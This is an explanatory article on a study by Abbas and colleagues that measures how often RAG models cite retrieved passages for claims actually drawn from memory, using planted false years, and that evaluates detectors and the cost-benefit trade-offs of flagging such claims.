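1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and adds citations.
2. The researchers find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
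3. They replace it throughout the passages, including the titles, with a false one. By default, a year moves by 18 to 40 years.
4. The model answers again. The claim counts as context-based if it contains the false number and as memory-based if it contains the original.

In one example, the edited passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of the passages, so the claim counts as memory-based. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model gave its release date as June 29, 1967, so that claim counts as context-based even though it is false.

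The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. The table covers five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. The last two columns show how many claims of each kind had at least one citation.

| Model | Memory-based claims | Rate | Memory-based claims with a citation | Context-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
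| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited a source for 89–100% of their memory-based claims, about as often as for their context-based ones, so a citation is almost no help in telling the two apart. The two smallest models cited less often overall because they were worse at following the format.

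Larger Qwen models tended to make more claims from memory, but the differences between the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions are uncertain. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

In 140 cases, a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but objected to it. When asked about the last season of *Jersey Shore*, for example, it repeated the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as context-based. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory-based rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. The other five models combined gave only six such answers.

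Three people also labelled 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority label matched the automatic one 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, they labelled the answer memory-based when the automatic label was context-based. In 15 of those 18, the answer followed the passage while objecting to it.

### A title that gave the answer away

An earlier round of human labelling had uncovered a serious error. The researchers had replaced numbers in the text of each passage but not in its title. For example, a passage could be titled "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text gave the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title, but the procedure labelled the answer memory-based. Depending on the condition, the true number still appeared in a title or in the question in 31–95% of the cases labelled memory-based.

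Correcting this lowered the rate from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On two other question sets, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 14.7% to 4.5% and from 16.2% to 2.4%, though the corrected figures are based on only four and three memory-based claims, respectively. Before they found the error, Abbas and colleagues had thought the result was stable because the uncorrected rates were similar across datasets.

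### What the labels measure

The corrected rates still depend on how far the researchers move a date. They tried three distances on two of the models:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The model gives its original answer before the edit, so the answer's source cannot depend on which false year the researchers choose later. Yet for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims labelled memory-based more than triples from the smallest change to the year to the largest. The labels must therefore partly measure how readily a model rejects an implausible date. Abbas and colleagues accept this and describe what they measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the labels come closest to measuring the source when the change is smallest.

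Even the 4.6% and 8.5% could overestimate or underestimate how many original claims came from memory, because the contradiction itself may change whether a model uses its memory or the retrieved source.

Qwen2.5-7B's rate also depended on the prompt, rising from 5.4% with no worked examples of cited answers to 12.6% with four. Varying the number of passages from one to ten made no significant difference.

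The procedure works only for claims that contain a number it can replace. About 70% of the ASQA answers had one, but only 16.5% and 21.8% of the answers in the other two question sets did. It also leaves out the 19–24% of cases in which the model's second answer contained neither number. The results don't show whether memory plays a larger or smaller part in those answers, or in claims about names, causes or events.

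### Why checking for support doesn't work

The standard automatic check on a citation uses an entailment model, a classifier that takes a passage and a claim and returns a high score if the claim appears to follow from the passage. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low scores could identify claims a language model had made from memory. They used each claim's highest score from any of the retrieved passages, so that a misplaced citation would not lower the score.

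It did no better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across the six models. Three other entailment models had similar results. For Qwen2.5-7B, checking only the cited passages gave 0.53.

Abbas and colleagues attribute this to how post-rationalised citations arise. If a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees, the passage will support the claim, and an entailment model will correctly approve it. That argument holds for ordinary passages, and no improvement in entailment models would enable them to flag these citations.

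However, it does not explain the result for the cited passages, because the edit had removed the original number from all of them. None of the 35 memory-based claims from Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage containing the number in the claim, whereas 96.5% of the cited context-based claims did. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the entailment model gave the memory-based claims a higher average score (0.33 compared with 0.21). It evidently did not detect that the dates differed, which is a weakness of the classifier. Experiments on edited passages can't confirm the more general argument, because the edits make the memory-based claims disagree with their sources.

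### Ten detectors on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods using the same claims and labels. Most measure how removing some or all of the context changes the model's predictions. These methods weren't designed to distinguish memory-based claims from context-based ones, so a low score here doesn't mean that a method fails at its intended job.

| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
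|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence at the number | Change in predictions without the context | 0.79 |
| Change in entropy at the number | The same | 0.79 |
| ConSens | Change over the whole sentence | 0.70 |
| Sentence likelihood | The same | 0.67 |
| Four passage-level measures | Effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Entailment | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
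| TrustMargin | Relative likelihood of the answers from memory and from the passages | 0.46 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v) \log_2 P(v)$$

Suppose that, without the passages, a model assigns equal probability to eight possible years. Its entropy is 3 bits. If the passages make one year nearly certain, the entropy falls by about 3 bits, to nearly zero. If the model instead starts with a probability of 0.9 for one year and 0.1 for another, its entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the passages can lower it by at most that much. A small change is therefore a sign that the claim may have come from memory.

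Measuring the change at the number itself works better than averaging it over a sentence because the other words carry little information about where the number came from. Deleting individual passages works worse, partly because another passage often repeats the same fact. Abbas and colleagues also tested ContextCite, which deletes many random combinations of text. Its AUROC was 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B.

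The best scores also overstate how well a detector would work in a product. The researchers knew which number they had changed, but a detector in use would have to check every number in an answer and report the most suspicious. Checking every number lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67. With about four numbers in each answer, the detector ranked the right one first about half the time.

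### The detector measures what the model knows

The most successful warning signal for a number is the change in entropy when the model is given the passages, but it hardly depends on what the model does with them. On the five larger models, its average AUROC was 0.77. The entropy without any passages had the same average, so running the model again with the passages added almost nothing. The entropy with the passages was no better than guessing.

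Abbas and colleagues examined this further by checking whether Qwen2.5-7B could produce each number when it had no passages:

| | Followed the edited passages | Kept the original number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could produce the number unaided | 191 | 29 | 220 |
| Could not | 199 | 6 | 205 |

When the model already knew the number, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it didn't. But it still followed the edited passages in 191 of the 220 cases where it knew the number.

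If we flagged every claim the model could have made unaided, we would catch 29 of the 35 memory-based claims (83%), but we would also flag 191 of the 390 context-based ones, so only 13% of the flags would be right. This crude rule has an AUROC of 0.67, so it accounts for a good part of the detector's 0.78 on this model.

Among the 220 claims the model already knew, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.65. Some of the remaining performance may also reflect what the model knows, since *ClashEval* found that models resist a document more when they are more confident in their own answer. Known claims are also the hard cases in ordinary use, where the passage often agrees with the model's memory.

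Abbas and colleagues tested only signals from the model's output probabilities. Methods that use attention or hidden states, such as the probes that Boer and colleagues trained, might still detect something that the probabilities miss. To find out, researchers would have to test them on claims that the model already knew, because a probe could score well overall just by detecting whether the model knew a claim.

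A simpler option is to ask the model. Wallat and colleagues suggest letting a model cite "model memory" as a source, which would be useful if the model could recognize when it was answering from memory. When Afendulev and colleagues asked four models where their answers had come from, the models nearly always named the document if it stated the answer and their own knowledge if it was irrelevant. They named the document even for facts as familiar as the capital of France. These reports may be true, but a model would give the same ones if it only checked whether the document contained the answer. Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such reports are accurate in general.

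### When is a flag worth raising?

Suppose a model makes 1,000 citable claims, and 8.2% of them come from memory, as in the main test of Qwen2.5-7B. That is 82 claims from memory and 918 from context. Suppose also that a detector catches 60% of the claims from memory and wrongly flags 15% of the others. These rates are illustrative, and probably a little better than the tested detector could achieve. It would correctly flag about 49 claims and wrongly flag about 138, so only 26% of its flags would be correct.

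Whether such flags are worth raising depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let a false flag cost 1, for the time a reader spends rechecking a sound citation, and let a missed memory-based claim cost $c$. If a detector raises $F$ flags with precision $p$, the $pF$ correct ones each save $c$, and the $(1-p)F$ false ones each cost 1. The net saving is

$$cpF - (1-p)F = F\,\big(p(1+c) - 1\big)$$

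This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a missed claim and a false flag are equally harmful, more than half the flags must be right for the detector to be worth using. If a missed claim is three times as harmful, more than a quarter must be right. The detector in the example, at 26%, would be barely worth using in that second case. Counting a false flag as 1 unit of harm and a missed claim as 3, the 82 memory-based claims would cause 246 units if nobody flagged anything, and the detector would reduce that by about 10.

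The table applies the same illustrative detector to other rates from the study. The last column shows how many times as harmful as a false flag a missed claim must be before flagging is worthwhile.

| Share of claims from memory | Correct flags per 1,000 claims | False flags | Precision | Break-even $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 7 | 148 | 5% | 21 |
| 4.6% (Qwen2.5-7B, smallest edits) | 28 | 143 | 16% | 5.2 |
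| 8.2% (Qwen2.5-7B, default) | 49 | 138 | 26% | 2.8 |
| 15.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 94 | 126 | 43% | 1.3 |

For the same model, the break-even cost is 2.8 or 5.2, depending on which of two reasonable ways of editing a date is used. At the 8.2% rate, a detector that caught 60% of memory-based claims must wrongly flag fewer than about 5% of the other claims for most of its flags to be right.

Abbas and colleagues made the same calculation with their real detector. When missed claims and false flags were weighted equally, flagging did not reduce the total weighted error for any of the six models, however many claims they flagged. Precision peaked at 45%, on Qwen2.5-14B. When a missed claim counted three times as much as a false flag, flagging reduced the weighted error by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.9% for Llama, but not at all for the other three. The largest reduction was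 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B when a missed claim counted five times as much as a false flag, and it required flagging 35% of that model's claims.

Qwen2.5-14B's results look better partly because the researchers excluded the 140 answers in which the model followed the passage but objected to it. A fifth of the remaining claims were memory-based. Including the 140 answers would have lowered that share to 13.3%, and probably lowered the precision too.

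Detecting citations that don't support their claims involves the same trade-off. In the study by Dassen and colleagues, a third of the best detector's flags on the 8-billion-parameter model were right, so using it would be worthwhile if missing a bad citation were at least twice as harmful as a false flag. Another method they tried, based on the model's estimate of whether its output was true, caught 91.5% of the bad citations on that model, but only 15.5% of its flags were right. Since about 19% of all the citations were bad, flagging citations at random would have been slightly more precise.

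The operator of a RAG system would have to estimate how many of its claims come from memory before deciding whether to flag any. When Abbas and colleagues estimated that share from the detector's scores alone, the result was far too high. Even with 150 labelled claims, the estimate was off by 4.2 percentage points, about half of the 8.2% rate they measured for Qwen2.5-7B. Repeating the substitution test on the operator's own documents would give a better estimate, but only for claims with numbers, and the estimate would still depend on how much the test changed those numbers. The operator might not be able to run the detector on the most capable models, because it needs token probabilities with and without the passages, and Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not expose these. The study tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the share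 keeps rising with size.
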